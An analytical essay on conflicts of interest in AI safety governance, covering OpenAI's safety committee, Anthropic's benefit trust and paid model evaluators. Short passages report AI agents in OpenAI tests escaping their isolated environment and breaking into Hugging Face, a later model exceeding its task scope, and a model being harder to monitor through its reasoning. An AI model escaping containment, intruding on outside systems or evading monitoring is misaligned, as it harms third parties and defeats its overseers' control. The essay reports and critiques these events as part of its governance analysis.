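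Most of the directors who made the decision had no money at stake, as the 2019 rule intended, but most of the people who reversed it did. The Harvard Law Review's *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance* argues that OpenAI had protected its board against the wrong group. Its structure kept ordinary investors from pressuring directors, but OpenAI also gave equity to its employees and to Microsoft, which supplied its computing power. The article calls such people and companies "superstakeholders." They want profit as much as any shareholder does, and they can also cripple the company by withdrawing skills or computing power that it cannot replace.

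A large shareholding also gives employees a reason to take risks. Someone who earns only a salary has reason to be cautious, because she gains little if a risky product succeeds and may lose her job if it fails. OpenAI's employees had a lot to lose in November 2023. A sale of their shares that closed three months later valued the company at $80 billion, up from $29 billion the year before. During the crisis that month, outside investors were pulling out of such sales and considering valuing the equity at zero.

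Suppose a lab has 1,000 employees who each hold $1 million of its shares. A delay that cuts the share price by 10 percent costs them $100 million in total. A director without shares loses nothing, but she has to face the employees who lost money.

The timing fits this argument, though the article acknowledges that it is partly speculation. Employees also had other reasons to sign. The directors had barely explained themselves, many of the staff admired Altman, and signing became safer once most colleagues had done it. The episode shows that directors with no financial stake can still lose to people who have one, but it cannot show how many employees would have signed without equity.

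The article suggests giving employees more shares if the company meets safety goals and fewer if accidents happen. It also notes that safety is hard to measure, so whoever measures it would have great influence over pay, and that such awards usually pay out after about three years, while some harms could take much longer to appear.

### The committee's powers

OpenAI formed its Safety and Security Committee in May 2024 (OpenAI, 2024). Six of its nine original members worked for the company, including Sam Altman, and it could only make recommendations to the full board. *Sam Altman is off of OpenAI's new safety board* (Morris, 2024) reports that Altman left the committee that September and that it gained the authority to delay a launch until the company had dealt with safety concerns. The new chair was Zico Kolter, who heads the machine learning department at Carnegie Mellon University.

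The committee's current position comes from two agreements that OpenAI made in October 2025 with the attorneys general of California and Delaware, who obtained commitments in return for not opposing the conversion of its business into a PBC. Under the California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025), the SSC remains a committee of the nonprofit, now named the OpenAI Foundation, and a contract gives it "an effective approval right" over the company's actions on safety and security. The committee can require changes to a model or halt its release, even if the model is within OpenAI's own risk limits.

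Under an approval right, a tied vote or an absent member holds a model back instead of letting it through. But OpenAI has published neither the contract nor the 2024 board resolution that defines the committee's authority, so outsiders don't know which decisions count as "safety and security."

The agreements also require OpenAI's directors to consider only the mission, not stockholders' financial interests, when they decide on safety and security. A PBC's directors normally balance profit against other interests. The requirement gives directors legal protection if they block a profitable model, but it does much less to reduce unconscious bias.

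### Two boards with nearly the same members

The Foundation appoints and can remove the company's directors. This is a weak check if the same people sit on both boards, because they would be supervising themselves. According to Not For Private Gain (2026), a coalition that campaigned against the restructuring, the Foundation had ten directors in early September 2026, and all except Kolter were also directors of the company.

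The Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) gave OpenAI a year to have at least two Foundation directors, including the SSC's chair, who are not on the company's board. Paul Christiano became the second in September 2026, about seven weeks before the deadline. He and Kolter, the chair, can observe the company's board meetings without voting, and Kolter receives all the information that its directors regularly get.

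The committee appears to have five members, if nobody else has joined or left.

| Member | Votes on the company's board? | Known outside tie |
|---|---|---|
| Zico Kolter, chair | No | Co-founded Gray Swan, an AI security company |
| Paul Christiano | No | Adviser at CAISI, where he recuses himself from OpenAI matters |
| Adam D'Angelo | Yes | Runs Quora, a major OpenAI customer |
| Paul Nakasone | Yes | No commercial tie on the coalition's list |
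| Nicole Seligman | Yes | No commercial tie on the coalition's list |

If the committee decides by majority, the three company directors could approve a release over the objections of both Kolter and Christiano. The full Foundation board, nine of whose 11 directors sit on the company's board, could presumably replace members who blocked too many releases. OpenAI must notify California's attorney general before it materially changes the committee's authority, but does not need his consent.

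A majority of the company's directors must be independent. The California agreement defines an independent director as one who is not an employee or manager and has "no relationship or interest that could compromise their judgment." The company's board decides who meets the second condition. The definition does not mention shares, and it applies to the board rather than to the SSC.

According to Not For Private Gain, six of the ten Foundation directors have commercial ties to OpenAI or its market. Bret Taylor, who chairs both boards, runs Sierra, which builds customer service chatbots with OpenAI's models. Two directors who joined in July 2026 lead Nubank and BNY, banks that are large OpenAI customers. Of the six, only D'Angelo is on the safety committee. His company's platform, Poe, sells access to OpenAI's models and could lose some business if a release were delayed, though probably not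 much, because it also offers models from other labs. Hoffman left the board over a similar conflict in 2023.

### Can the committee's members own OpenAI shares?

Public documents don't seem to show how independent the committee is. The California agreement requires "robust" conflict-of-interest policies, but OpenAI has not released them, and neither agreement contains a rule on committee members' own equity. In 2023 OpenAI said its independent directors held none. It does not appear to have said the same of the safety committee's members since the restructuring. Delaware law would let the members who are company directors vote on releases while owning company stock.

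The records on pay are also incomplete. Grantable, a site that republishes charities' tax filings, lists Kolter, D'Angelo, Nakasone and Seligman at five hours a week in 2024, with no compensation shown. The same table is blank for Altman, who draws a salary, so the members could have received money from another part of OpenAI. Equity would be even easier to miss, because OpenAI's filing for 2023 left out any equity-based pay its officers may have received (Fortune, 2024).

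If the members own no shares and earn no fees, they have less to lose from a delay than the directors of most companies. But five hours a week is very little time to oversee a company that releases models as often as OpenAI does. The main text of the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), OpenAI's safety report on one model, is more than 70 pages long. The committee needs full-time help, but Not For Private Gain found no public evidence that the Foundation has any staff for overseeing the company. Without staff, members have to rely on company employees who own equity to tell them what went wrong.

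OpenAI could settle the question of ownership with one sentence stating that no SSC member holds or will receive its equity. The statement should cover unvested awards, interests held through investment funds, and shares kept from an earlier job, such as Christiano's at OpenAI.

### The Foundation's $190 billion stake

Even if no committee member owns OpenAI stock, they all serve a charity, the OpenAI Foundation, whose wealth is largely OpenAI stock. In October 2025 the Foundation received about 26 percent of the company, a stake then worth $130 billion. In March 2026 OpenAI raised $122 billion at a valuation of $852 billion. If all the money bought new shares, the Foundation's stake fell to about 22.3 percent, worth roughly $190 billion. The Foundation will receive more shares if OpenAI's value grows more than tenfold over 15 years.

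A 10 percent fall in OpenAI's value would cost the Foundation $19 billion. In March the Foundation planned to spend at least $1 billion over the following year, so the loss would equal 19 years of grants at that rate. Some of this money goes to research on curing diseases. A committee member who feels responsible for that work could hesitate to approve a costly delay, even if she isn't thinking about her own finances.

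The agreements forbid her to take the loss into account, since the Foundation is a stockholder like any other. She gains nothing personally, so her conflict is milder than that of our overseer with $2 million of shares. But the bargaining experiments suggest that people can favor an organization they represent even when they are paid a flat fee. The Foundation's planned spending is so small compared with its wealth that a temporary fall in the share price need not affect any grant for years. A director who keeps this in mind should find it easier to disregard the loss.

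Recusal cannot solve the problem, because every member of the SSC is a director of the Foundation and would have to step aside. The Foundation could solve it by selling most of its shares in the company and investing the proceeds in a diversified fund. It could apparently still appoint the company's directors after the sale, because its control comes from a special class of stock that it would keep.

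The Foundation couldn't sell $190 billion of a private company's shares quickly at a good price, and OpenAI postponed its stock market listing in September 2026, according to NPR's *Anthropic and OpenAI CEOs call for AI development to slow down* (2026). Selling would also mean missing out on any further rise in the shares' value, money the Foundation could have spent on charity. Selling a fixed portion each year after a listing would be a reasonable compromise, provided the Foundation set the schedule in advance so that sales didn't depend on what the committee knew about the next model.

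### Zico Kolter and Gray Swan

Kolter is a co-founder and the chief technical adviser of Gray Swan, a company that sells AI security services. He therefore has a stake in the market for making models safe while chairing the committee that decides whether OpenAI's models are safe enough. OpenAI (2024) disclosed his advisory role when it announced his appointment, but did not mention that he had co-founded Gray Swan or describe any recusal arrangement.

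OpenAI and Gray Swan have worked together. OpenAI's safety reports on o1 (December 2024) and o3-mini (January 2025) include results from Gray Swan's Arena, an online contest in which people try to get models to produce harmful output. Kolter was already chairing the SSC at the time. OpenAI does not appear to have disclosed whether it paid for the tests or whether Kolter recused himself from related matters.

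This conflict could bias Kolter in either direction. If Gray Swan wants OpenAI's business, he has a reason to please the executives who award contracts. But he also has a reason to demand more security testing, because his company sells it. If he insists on extra tests, he may be doing what the public would want, but outsiders couldn't tell whether he was also thinking of Gray Swan's sales.

Kolter's work at Gray Swan also helps qualify him for the post. His research group developed automated ways to get past language models' safeguards, and few people know as much about how those safeguards fail. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode, one of OpenAI's sharpest critics, told O'Brien that Kolter seemed a good choice. Nobody appears to have alleged that Gray Swan has influenced any of his decisions.

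Stepping aside from contract negotiations would not be enough, because Kolter would still have to judge his own company's work if the committee reviewed a new model using Gray Swan's results. If he recused himself from the whole review, the committee would lose its chair and one of its two leading technical experts. The simplest remedy would be for OpenAI to buy no services from Gray Swan while he is on the committee. Gray Swan could also publish which other labs are its clients, because those labs might benefit from a delay at OpenAI.

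### Delays and approvals

Kolter had declined to tell O'Brien whether the committee had ever held back a model. In May 2026, he testified in Musk's lawsuit against Altman and OpenAI that "there were two times where we sort of formally requested a delay," according to the trial transcript that Not For Private Gain quotes. He said that on many other occasions the committee's requests for more data had ended up delaying a model. He also said that the company had never pushed back.

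This testimony is the best public evidence that the committee uses its power. It came from the committee's own chair, but he gave it under oath, and even OpenAI's critics call it encouraging. No public account gives the models, dates or reasons for the delays, so we can't easily tell how much they hurt OpenAI. A company might readily accept a three-day delay but fight a three-month one. The lack of pushback could mean that executives respect the committee, or that it has not yet asked for anything they badly wanted to refuse.

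Two months after the testimony, OpenAI disclosed that AI agents in its own tests had escaped their isolated environment and broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. On June 27, staff had linked suspicious activity to the tests but advised that stopping them "was not required." OpenAI assigned the SSC to oversee the investigation. It is not publicly known whether anyone had told the committee about the earlier warning signs. The committee's authority covers how OpenAI develops models as well as how it releases them, so those signs probably fell within its authority even before the attack.

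The release of GPT-6 Astra in September 2026 was a harder test. In *Path to Astra*, OpenAI rated it the company's first model to reach the "Critical" level for cybersecurity, meaning it can find unknown security flaws in many well-protected systems and develop ways to exploit them without step-by-step human guidance. InfoQ's *GPT-6 Astra Is the First Model OpenAI Classifies as Critical for Cybersecurity* (2026) adds that the model was also substantially harder to monitor through its written reasoning.

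OpenAI had promised to update its Preparedness Framework, the rules it uses to decide when a model is safe to release, before any model reached that level. *Not For Private Gain* says OpenAI had not done so when it gave Astra the rating. OpenAI did take other precautions. It paused much of its work on Astra in August until it had improved security, and it added monitoring that uses about 20 percent more computing power (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*). It also limited the strongest cyber tools to a small group of testers (Fried, 2026, *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber capabilities*).

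The SSC has the final say on releases such as Astra, according to *OpenAI adds a prominent AI doomer to its board of directors* (Ammon News, 2026, republished from TechCrunch). It presumably approved Astra, but there seems to be no public record of its vote, reasons or any conditions it set. The committee might have proposed the precautions, or executives might have chosen them before it met. Christiano joined a few days after the release and so had no vote on it.

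Later that month OpenAI held back the next version, GPT-6.1 Astra, because it did not stay within the scope of its tasks (Kobie, 2026, *OpenAI won't release next Astra model over safety worries*). It is unclear whether the committee ordered the delay or merely agreed to it, so the delay is better evidence of the company's caution than of the committee's independence.

### OpenAI's reply to its critics

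OpenAI (2025) told California's attorney general in May 2025 that it "is and will remain fully compliant" with its legal obligations, and that a fair account of the facts refutes many of its critics' arguments. OpenAI sent that letter five months before the agreements, so it does not resolve doubts about how the SSC works now. KPBS (2025) reported that OpenAI did not respond when the nonprofit newsroom CalMatters asked in October 2025 what would keep the Foundation independent.

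When asked at the Musk trial whether the nonprofit had staff for safety research, Taylor, who chairs both boards, called it a "grantmaking organization" and said the company was the part of OpenAI that "ensures safety." That is a fair description of who does the daily work, since a small committee cannot run a lab's safety tests. But the attorneys general left the committee with the nonprofit so that someone outside the company could overrule it, and Taylor did not mention that role.

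The committee also needs employees who will bring it bad news. In the fall of 2026, OpenAI fired three safety researchers. *The White House wants AI companies to police themselves* (Koch 2026), an opinion piece by three critics, reports that one had been a contact for outside investigators of the Hugging Face attack and another had worked with the board on keeping AI reasoning readable. OpenAI said the researchers "mishandled sensitive information outside established company procedures," which they dispute. The public evidence does not settle who is right. Either way, other employees may now be more careful about whom they talk to, and a committee without its own staff can't easily find out what they would have told it.

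OpenAI's best reply so far is that it appointed a skeptic to the committee. Christiano has said that the other members take the risks seriously and has written that the world should judge AI developers by "externally verifiable behavior and results." The committee could meet that standard without revealing trade secrets by publishing a short notice after each major release, with the date of its decision, the vote, any conditions, and the names of members who recused themselves.

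## Does Anthropic's trust, whose members own no shares, solve the problem?

OpenAI has not said whether the members of its safety committee own its shares. Anthropic has disclosed that the trustees of its Long-Term Benefit Trust (LTBT), which elects most of its directors, have no financial stake in the company. Our overseer would have to give up her $2 million of shares to join them. A trustee who helps to choose a cautious board loses no money if that board later delays a model. But the trustees don't normally make decisions about models, and the executives who make those decisions own a great deal of stock.

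### How the trustees get their power

Anthropic gave its reasons for the trust in 2023. Customers, workers and suppliers can bargain with a company over the harm it does them, but the general public can't, and AI might harm the public a great deal. The directors of an ordinary company answer only to stockholders, who can elect, remove and sue them. Anthropic therefore made the trust a stockholder. The trust holds a special class of stock, Class T, which carries the right to elect and remove directors but no claim on the company's earnings.

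Anthropic's board chose the first five trustees after a year-long search. Since then the trustees have chosen their own successors by majority vote. Zinner (2026), in *Anthropic After the IPO*, takes the current rules from the company's final prospectus. Trustees serve one-year terms and can be reappointed without limit. They must notify the board's nominating and governance committee before they appoint anyone, though the committee does not appear to have a veto.

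Anthropic's president, Daniela Amodei, sits on that committee. Nasdaq normally requires companies to have an independent one, but it exempts Anthropic because the trust controls the board, according to *Who controls powerful AI?*, a Reuters report carried by KSL. The exemption is an odd side effect of a structure meant to make the board more independent of management.

Anthropic pays the trustees only for their service. A fixed fee does not rise with the share price, so it gives a trustee no reason to favor a release. She may want to keep the fee, but her fellow trustees, not the executives, decide whether to reappoint her.

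### What the trustees can do about a model

Anthropic told investors that the trustees have no authority over daily management or strategy, according to Popular AI's *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (2026). The trustees influence models mainly through the directors they choose and the advice they give. Sharma's *Anthropic's IPO filing raises a costly question* (2026) reports that under the Responsible Scaling Policy, the company's rules for managing dangerous capabilities, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer have the final say on whether a risk assessment is adequate and whether the resulting plan to develop or release a model can go ahead.

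As an important exception, both the board and the trust must approve the written risk report if Anthropic's case relies heavily on the argument that releasing its model would add little risk because rival models already give the same help. For example, Anthropic might make this argument if a new model could help someone attack a power grid and the company couldn't show that its safeguards would prevent this.

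This appears to be the only point at which people without shares vote directly on a model. A vote makes sense here because a company in a race will find the argument tempting. But executives could avoid the vote by basing the same decision mostly on their safeguards. Sharma also asks who makes sure the company gets the required approvals before proceeding. There seems to be no public record of the trustees approving or rejecting a report.

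The 2023 terms also entitle the trust to notice of certain actions that could "significantly alter the corporation or its business." A merger would clearly qualify, but the launch of a powerful model might not. Even when notice is required, it only gives the trustees time to object.

For three years, outsiders had to guess at much of this. On October 22, 2026, Bilanz's *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (2026), a German version of a Wall Street Journal article, still described the trust as opaque and its terms as undisclosed. Anthropic published the trust agreement four days later, along with its registration statement.

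### A majority that depends on one seat

The trust elects four of Anthropic's seven directors, but in early October 2026 one of those seats was empty. *Anthropic's corporate structure*, a post on the forum LessWrong by the pseudonymous writer loops (2026), lists the three people the trust had elected: Reed Hastings, who co-founded Netflix; Chris Liddell, a former Trump White House official; and Vas Narasimhan, who runs the drug company Novartis. The other directors were Dario and Daniela Amodei and Yasmin Razavi, whom investors had elected.

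If the two groups had disagreed about a release, the vote would have been 3–3. Under the charter then in force, the chief executive broke ties, so Dario Amodei would have decided.

A vacancy like this could recur, because the trustees can fill only three of the trust's four seats on their own. If they can't get approval for their fourth candidate, they have no majority.

### Who holds the votes since the listing

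Anthropic's shares began trading on November 19, 2026. In the listing, its seven co-founders received a single Class F share, which they hold through a company of their own. The share has no claim on profits but carries 50.1 percent of the vote on general matters, however many ordinary shares Anthropic sells. A majority of the founders still involved decides how to vote it. If they can't agree, its votes generally follow those of the ordinary shareholders.

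| Group | Financial stake | Formal power |
|---|---|---|
| Trustees | None beyond their fee | Elect four of seven directors; approve some risk reports |
| Co-founders | Large shareholdings | 50.1 percent of the general vote, which elects the other three directors |
| Ordinary shareholders | Their shares | Share the remaining 49.9 percent |
| Amazon and Google | 14.6 and 13.4 percent of the stock | No vote on general matters |
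| Employees | Often paid partly in equity | Vote only on certain limited matters |

The last row matters because the founders and employees can together overrule the trust, according to Mowshowitz's close reading of the registration statement. The trust's members, who own no shares, choose most of the board, but those two groups, which do own shares, can jointly take that power away.

Anthropic's founders have promised to donate 80 percent of their wealth, ABC News reported. This weakens their financial motive but doesn't remove it. A founder with $10 billion of shares who keeps a fifth would lose $200 million of their own money if a delay cut the share price by 10 percent. The causes they support would lose the other $800 million, which may also influence them.

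### Can the trust's directors own shares?

Trustees who own no shares can elect directors who do, and those directors then have the conflict of interest that the trustees avoid. Delaware law allows this, and the trust's published terms do not seem to forbid it. Anthropic describes the trustees as "financially disinterested" on the cover of its registration statement but does not use the term for the directors they elect.

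Suppose the trust elects a director and the company grants her $1.2 million of shares, which vest in four equal yearly portions. After a year, $300,000 of the shares have vested and $900,000 have not. She must now vote on whether to delay a release, which would cut the share price by 10 percent. The delay would cost her $120,000, so she has a financial reason to vote for release.

But the trustees can remove her, and she would then lose the unvested $900,000. If she thinks there is more than about a 13 percent chance that they would remove her for approving the release, she does better financially by voting for delay. The shares could therefore make her more responsive to the trust, as long as the trustees learn how she voted and are willing to act. Those conditions are demanding for trustees who don't sit on the board and who serve one-year terms.

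A simpler rule would bar directors with safety duties from owning shares. The safety and risk committee of Anthropic's board helps oversee the safety and security of the company's models. In late October the committee's members were Narasimhan and Liddell, both elected by the trust. Barring two people from holding equity would cost the company almost nothing.

### Trustees who left

Four of the first five trustees had left by January 2026. Jason Matheny, who led the research organization RAND, left to avoid conflicts with its policy work, and Paul Christiano left to join the US AI Safety Institute. Their departures protected RAND and the institute from suspicion that Anthropic had influence there. Kanika Bahl and Zach Robinson, who both came from nonprofits, stepped down in January, when Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar joined.

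In August 2026, after about seven months as a trustee, Cuéllar stepped down to join Anthropic itself as its first chief global affairs officer, in charge of policy work and government relations. He had earlier been a justice of California's Supreme Court and president of the Carnegie Endowment, a foreign policy institute.

He left the trust to take the job, and Anthropic mentioned no cooling-off period when it announced the move. The company did not say what it would pay him or whether he would receive equity, though executives at his level usually do, and Anthropic was about to list its shares. It also did not say when talks about the job began or whether he recused himself from the trust's business after that.

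Nobody appears to have alleged that Cuéllar favored the company as a trustee, but no outsider could tell if he had. He was a trustee in April, when the trust elected Narasimhan, so he presumably helped choose one of the directors who supervise the management he later joined. The research on patent examiners found that they were lenient toward future employers in work that few people see, and the trustees' deliberations are even less visible than a patent file.

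His move may also affect the trustees who stay. Before August, they had little reason to think of the company as a future employer. Now they know that a trustee can become a senior executive within months. If the job comes with several million dollars of stock, the hope of getting it could influence a trustee more than the $2 million of shares influences our overseer.

The trust could fix this with fairly few drawbacks by barring trustees from working for Anthropic for two years after they leave, and by requiring them to step aside as soon as they discuss a job there. A long ban puts some candidates off, but most trustees so far have had established careers elsewhere, and the trust should probably worry about a candidate who would refuse these terms.

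High turnover causes problems even when nobody has a conflict of interest. In January 2026 the trust had only three members, so two people were enough to choose most of the board. The three were experts in global health, law and national security. By the time of the final prospectus, the trust had filled four of its five places. Mowshowitz considers it "a good governance body, not an AI safety body," which seems fair for the group of three. A trustee with no shares and little technical knowledge is honest about the risks she can see but depends on the company to point out the rest.

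### What a delay cost the shareholders

Reuters had expected Anthropic to be worth about $1.5 trillion when it listed. At that value, the 7 percent rise in its shares after it announced the November training delay was worth $105 billion, about $15 billion of it to Amazon. On this measure, shareholders gained from the safety decision.

Two circumstances probably softened the news. Ortutay reported that Dario Amodei said no specific incident or concern had prompted the delay, so investors did not have to worry about a newly discovered danger. The company had also just raised money through an offering and a private share sale, from which it expected to keep about $117 billion. A delay after an alarming test result, in a quarter when money was tight, could easily move the price the other way.

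Anthropic's bills give a rough idea of what a delay might cost. According to Zinner, about $70.7 billion of its contractual commitments, nearly all for computing and infrastructure, fall due in the year after September 30, 2026. Six weeks of that, the minimum length of the November delay, is about $8 billion. This figure assumes that every chip would stand idle, but Anthropic can use the capacity to serve customers or run smaller experiments. Sharma suggests that boards ask their finance chief to model a 90-day delay before they approve a launch. By the same crude method, that delay would cost about $17 billion, which Anthropic could now afford.

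It is unclear whether the trustees asked for the November delay, approved it or only heard about it. Their role in an earlier and more restrictive decision is also unclear. In April 2026, Anthropic gave only selected organizations access to Claude Mythos Preview because the model was unusually good at hacking. Anthropic gave up sales by doing this, at least for a while, so the decision would be good evidence that the trust works if the trustees insisted on it.

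The trustees may have done more than outsiders can see, because any advice they gave privately would not be visible. Anthropic's *2026 Public Benefit Report* (2026) ends with a commentary of about two pages from the trust, and the company plans to publish such a report every year. The trustees could use the commentary to list the risk reports they had voted on and any decision they had advised against.

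Mowshowitz had interpreted Anthropic's registration statement to mean that the company would slow down only if the whole industry did. Five weeks later, in November, Anthropic delayed its own training without waiting for its rivals. Its executives were somewhat more cautious than the filing had suggested, which is mildly encouraging about Amodei but is little evidence of what the trust could do if he disagreed with the trustees.

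### The objection that trustees answer to no one

A trustee who owns no shares also has one less reason to care what her decisions cost. Fried and Reiter (2026), in *AI Corporate Governance and Ben & Jerry’s Risk*, base their case against such bodies on this kind of freedom, calling the members "self-appointed mission guardians" and "agents without principals."

Critics usually complain that guardians will do too little, because the company needs investors' money and its staff own shares. Fried and Reiter think guardians may also do too much. Investors can't replace a guardian who wastes their money as easily as they can replace a director. Nor can the company pay her for success, since nobody can measure how much she has benefited humanity. She may therefore harm both the investors and her own cause, which Fried and Reiter call "double trouble."

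Their main example is the ice cream maker Ben & Jerry's. When Unilever bought it in 2000, Unilever agreed to a board of independent directors who would choose their own successors and protect the brand's social mission. For about two decades the two sides settled their disputes in private. Then in July 2021 the directors announced, over Unilever's objections, that Ben & Jerry's would not renew its Israeli licensee's license. Several US states sold their Unilever securities, and Unilever lost billions of dollars in market value. In 2022 Unilever gave the licensee everything it needed to permanently sell the ice cream in Israel and the territories Israel controls, although the directors had wanted to stop those sales.

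Fried and Reiter's other example is the OpenAI board that fired Sam Altman. They argue that the firing nearly wiped out the investors and ended with Altman back in charge and the most safety-minded researchers eventually leaving. The claim about investors is hard to dispute. But OpenAI now has a committee that can halt a release, which it did not have in 2023, so it is a little strong to say that the directors achieved the opposite of what they wanted.

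Fried and Reiter acknowledge that two cases are not many, and one of the cases has nothing to do with dangerous technology. Fried also discloses that he was an expert witness in a confidential arbitration connected to one of the disputes. But their argument about incentives does not depend on the cases. A trustee's lack of a financial stake does not help if she is badly wrong and nobody can remove her.

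Giving a trust member shares would not be a good remedy. The shares might discourage her from a pointless delay, but she would lose just as much from a necessary one.

Anthropic's 2023 explanation of the trust offers an answer to this objection, although it predates the paper. The company expected the trustees to stay out of ordinary commercial decisions and concentrate on extreme events. The trustees have a legal duty to see that Anthropic balances stockholders' financial interests against its mission and the interests of the people it affects. The directors, who owe duties to stockholders, make the decisions. If the trustees go badly wrong, a large enough supermajority of stockholders can change the trust without their consent. Anthropic called the arrangement an experiment and said it was not ready to recommend it to others.

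The legal duty is weaker than it sounds, because few people can enforce it. Under the trust agreement, outside shareholders can sue only if they have together held at least 10 percent of the relevant voting shares for a year, and they must keep those shares throughout the case. If Anthropic is worth $1.5 trillion, and Amazon's and Google's non-voting stock does not count, a 10 percent stake is worth roughly $100 billion. Shareholders with $2 million of stock in a listed PBC can sue over its failure to balance its interests. The company, the founders' voting company and the trustees can also enforce the trust agreement, so the parties best placed to hold the trustees to their duty include the management that the trust is supposed to check.

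### The objection that shareholders can remove them

Other critics think the trustees have too little freedom. *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless*, a 2024 forum post, pointed out that stockholders could apparently overrule, change or abolish the trust. It argued that Anthropic had not shown that the trust could do anything stockholders disliked.

Fried considers the same provision the best part of the design. He told Gioino (2026), in *Anthropic is about to sell a safety mission Wall Street can veto*, that trustees who fear removal will not go too far, and that he expects them to back off if investors strongly object. Fried and Reiter call the provision a "kill switch" and accept that it makes the trustees more likely to do too little. The two objections are closely related, because making it easier to remove reckless trustees also makes it easier to remove trustees who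 are right about a dangerous model.

Anthropic answers that a new kind of institution rarely works perfectly at first, so somebody must be able to repair it even if the trustees refuse. It tried to make overriding the trustees difficult by setting high thresholds that rise as the trust gains power. In Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (2023), the lawyers who designed the trust also reasoned that the need for a firm commitment grows as the technology becomes more powerful. The compromise is reasonable in principle. The 2024 post's complaint about secrecy is much weaker now that the trust agreement is public.

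The listing changed who would have to act, and the people to watch are now the founders and the employees. The founders hold 50.1 percent of the general vote, so outside investors could presumably do little without them. The idea that Wall Street can veto the safety mission therefore fits Anthropic less well than it did in June.

The trust's four directors might vote to hold back a finished model even though everyone expects the shares to fall by 10 percent, or $150 billion, as a result. If the founders agree, the trust has added little, because the chief executive could have held the model back anyway. If the founders disagree, they need the employees' help to overrule the trust. Employees who own shares would lose money from the delay, and OpenAI's staff took their chief executive's side in 2023. Anthropic's staff might behave differently, since many joined because of its concern for safety.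 The trust can prevail over the founders only if enough employees refuse to help remove it.

The trust will have much more power once most of the founders have left. The Class F share then disappears, and the board splits into three groups of directors with staggered three-year terms, which makes a takeover slower. Mowshowitz expects the trust to run Anthropic then. Earlier trustees will have chosen the trustees of that time, perhaps through several rounds of succession, and there will be no founders to overrule them. Fried and Reiter's warning would fit that trust much better than the present one, since the directors at Ben & Jerry's also caused little trouble for their first 20 years.

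## Can outside evaluators be kept free of the companies' money?

Anthropic's trustees and the members of OpenAI's safety committee rely on other people to tell them what a model can do. Employees who test the model often own shares in the lab. Outside evaluators can be more independent, but they usually need something from the lab too, such as fees or access to its models.

### Four ties to a lab

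Suppose our overseer keeps her $2 million of shares and takes a job at a private testing organization. It has 20 employees and gets $4 million of its $10 million yearly budget from testing the lab's models. A sale, a blind trust or recusal could deal with the conflict of interest from her shares.

Recusal does not remove the conflict of interest created by the fees, because the colleague who takes over works for the same organization. If a harsh report leads the lab to cancel its contract, the organization loses 40 percent of its income and perhaps eight of its 20 jobs. A blind trust cannot hide the contract from the people who carry it out. The whole organization could refuse to test the lab's models, but then another evaluator would have to test them, probably for a fee from the same lab.

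An evaluator that charges labs nothing still needs access to their models. Labs normally decide which outsiders may test a model before its release, so an evaluator that embarrasses a lab may not get to test the lab's next model. Every employee of the evaluator has reason to worry about that, even those who own no shares in the lab.

An evaluator's own investors or donors may also own shares in the lab it evaluates. Imagine a venture capital firm that owns 10 percent of a $200 million evaluator and $1 billion of a lab's shares. A report that cuts the lab's share price by 10 percent costs the firm $100 million. Even if the report doubles the evaluator's value by making it famous, the firm gains only $20 million. The firm has a say in who runs the evaluator, and the staff know who funds them, so it doesn't have to ask for a softer report.

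Some evaluators share investors with the companies whose models they test. Irregular, which has tested the security of OpenAI's and Anthropic's models, raised $80 million in 2025 from investors led by Sequoia Capital and Redpoint Ventures. Sequoia had also invested in OpenAI.

Nonprofits can have a similar problem with donors. The Decoder's *Former OpenAI policy chief launches institute for independent AI safety audits* reports that AVERI, which campaigns for outside audits of AI companies, raised $7.5 million, partly from AI company employees. Its founder, Miles Brundage, said these donors "know where the bodies are buried" and want more accountability. That is believable, since someone trying to protect their shares would be unlikely to fund a campaign for audits. But donors who own shares could still prefer lenient audits to strict ones.

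| Tie | Blind trust | Recusal | What could end it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staff own lab shares | Works once the trustee has sold them | Works if a colleague without shares can take over | Selling the shares |
| The lab pays fees | No effect | No effect | Money from elsewhere, and someone else to choose the evaluator |
| The lab can withdraw access | No effect | No effect | A right to access in law or in a contract |
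| Investors or donors own lab shares | Impractical for an investment firm | No effect | Refusing their money |

### Giving up the shares

People who own part of an evaluator have a different interest, because they gain when the rules require more testing. In 2024 Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, promoted a California bill that would have made developers of the largest models hire outside auditors. The center's political arm co-sponsored the bill. Critics pointed out that Hendrycks had co-founded Gray Swan, an AI security company that might profit from such a law. That July he announced that he would give up his stake and keep advising the company without pay. Zico Kolter, another co-founder, has kept his role there while chairing OpenAI's safety committee.

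Giving up the stake removed the simplest argument against Hendrycks, but California's governor still vetoed the bill that September. No rule had required Hendrycks to divest.

The SEC does not consider a financial auditor independent of a client if anyone on the audit team, or anyone who supervises the team, directly owns even one of the client's shares. The rule also covers their spouses and dependents, and the other partners in the office that leads the audit. An auditor who inherits a client's shares has 30 days to get rid of them.

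The American Institute of Certified Public Accountants, the profession's main US body, has ruled that an auditor who owns shares in a client is not independent, even if the shares are in a blind trust. Canadian ministers, by contrast, can satisfy the law by moving their shares into a blind trust.

Even a simple ban on owning shares has been hard for large firms to follow. In January 2000 the SEC released an outside consultant's report that counted 8,064 violations of the independence rules at the accounting firm PricewaterhouseCoopers. Almost half of the firm's 2,698 partners had reported at least one. At the time, the ban covered every partner in a firm, including those who did no work for the client. Later that year the SEC narrowed the ban to people who could influence the audit, and told the largest firms to track their staff's investments automatically.

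There is little direct evidence that the ban makes audits more accurate. The ban applies to the auditors of nearly every listed US company, so researchers have no obvious comparison group. The PricewaterhouseCoopers count doesn't help much, because it covers rule violations rather than inaccurate audits.

The larger limitation is that the client still pays the auditor. Enron, the energy company whose collapse brought down its auditor, Arthur Andersen, paid the firm about $52 million in 2000, roughly half of it for non-audit work. This was less than 1 percent of Andersen's worldwide revenue, but Enron was the most important client of the Houston office that audited it. Congress later restricted the other services that auditors may sell to the companies they audit, but those companies still pay for their own audits.

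### Auditors of polluting factories

The best evidence on how to pay evaluators comes from India. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) describes an experiment in Gujarat, an industrial state where a court has required yearly audits of heavily polluting plants since 1996. An auditor visits each plant three times a year, measures air and water pollution, and files a report with the state's pollution regulator.

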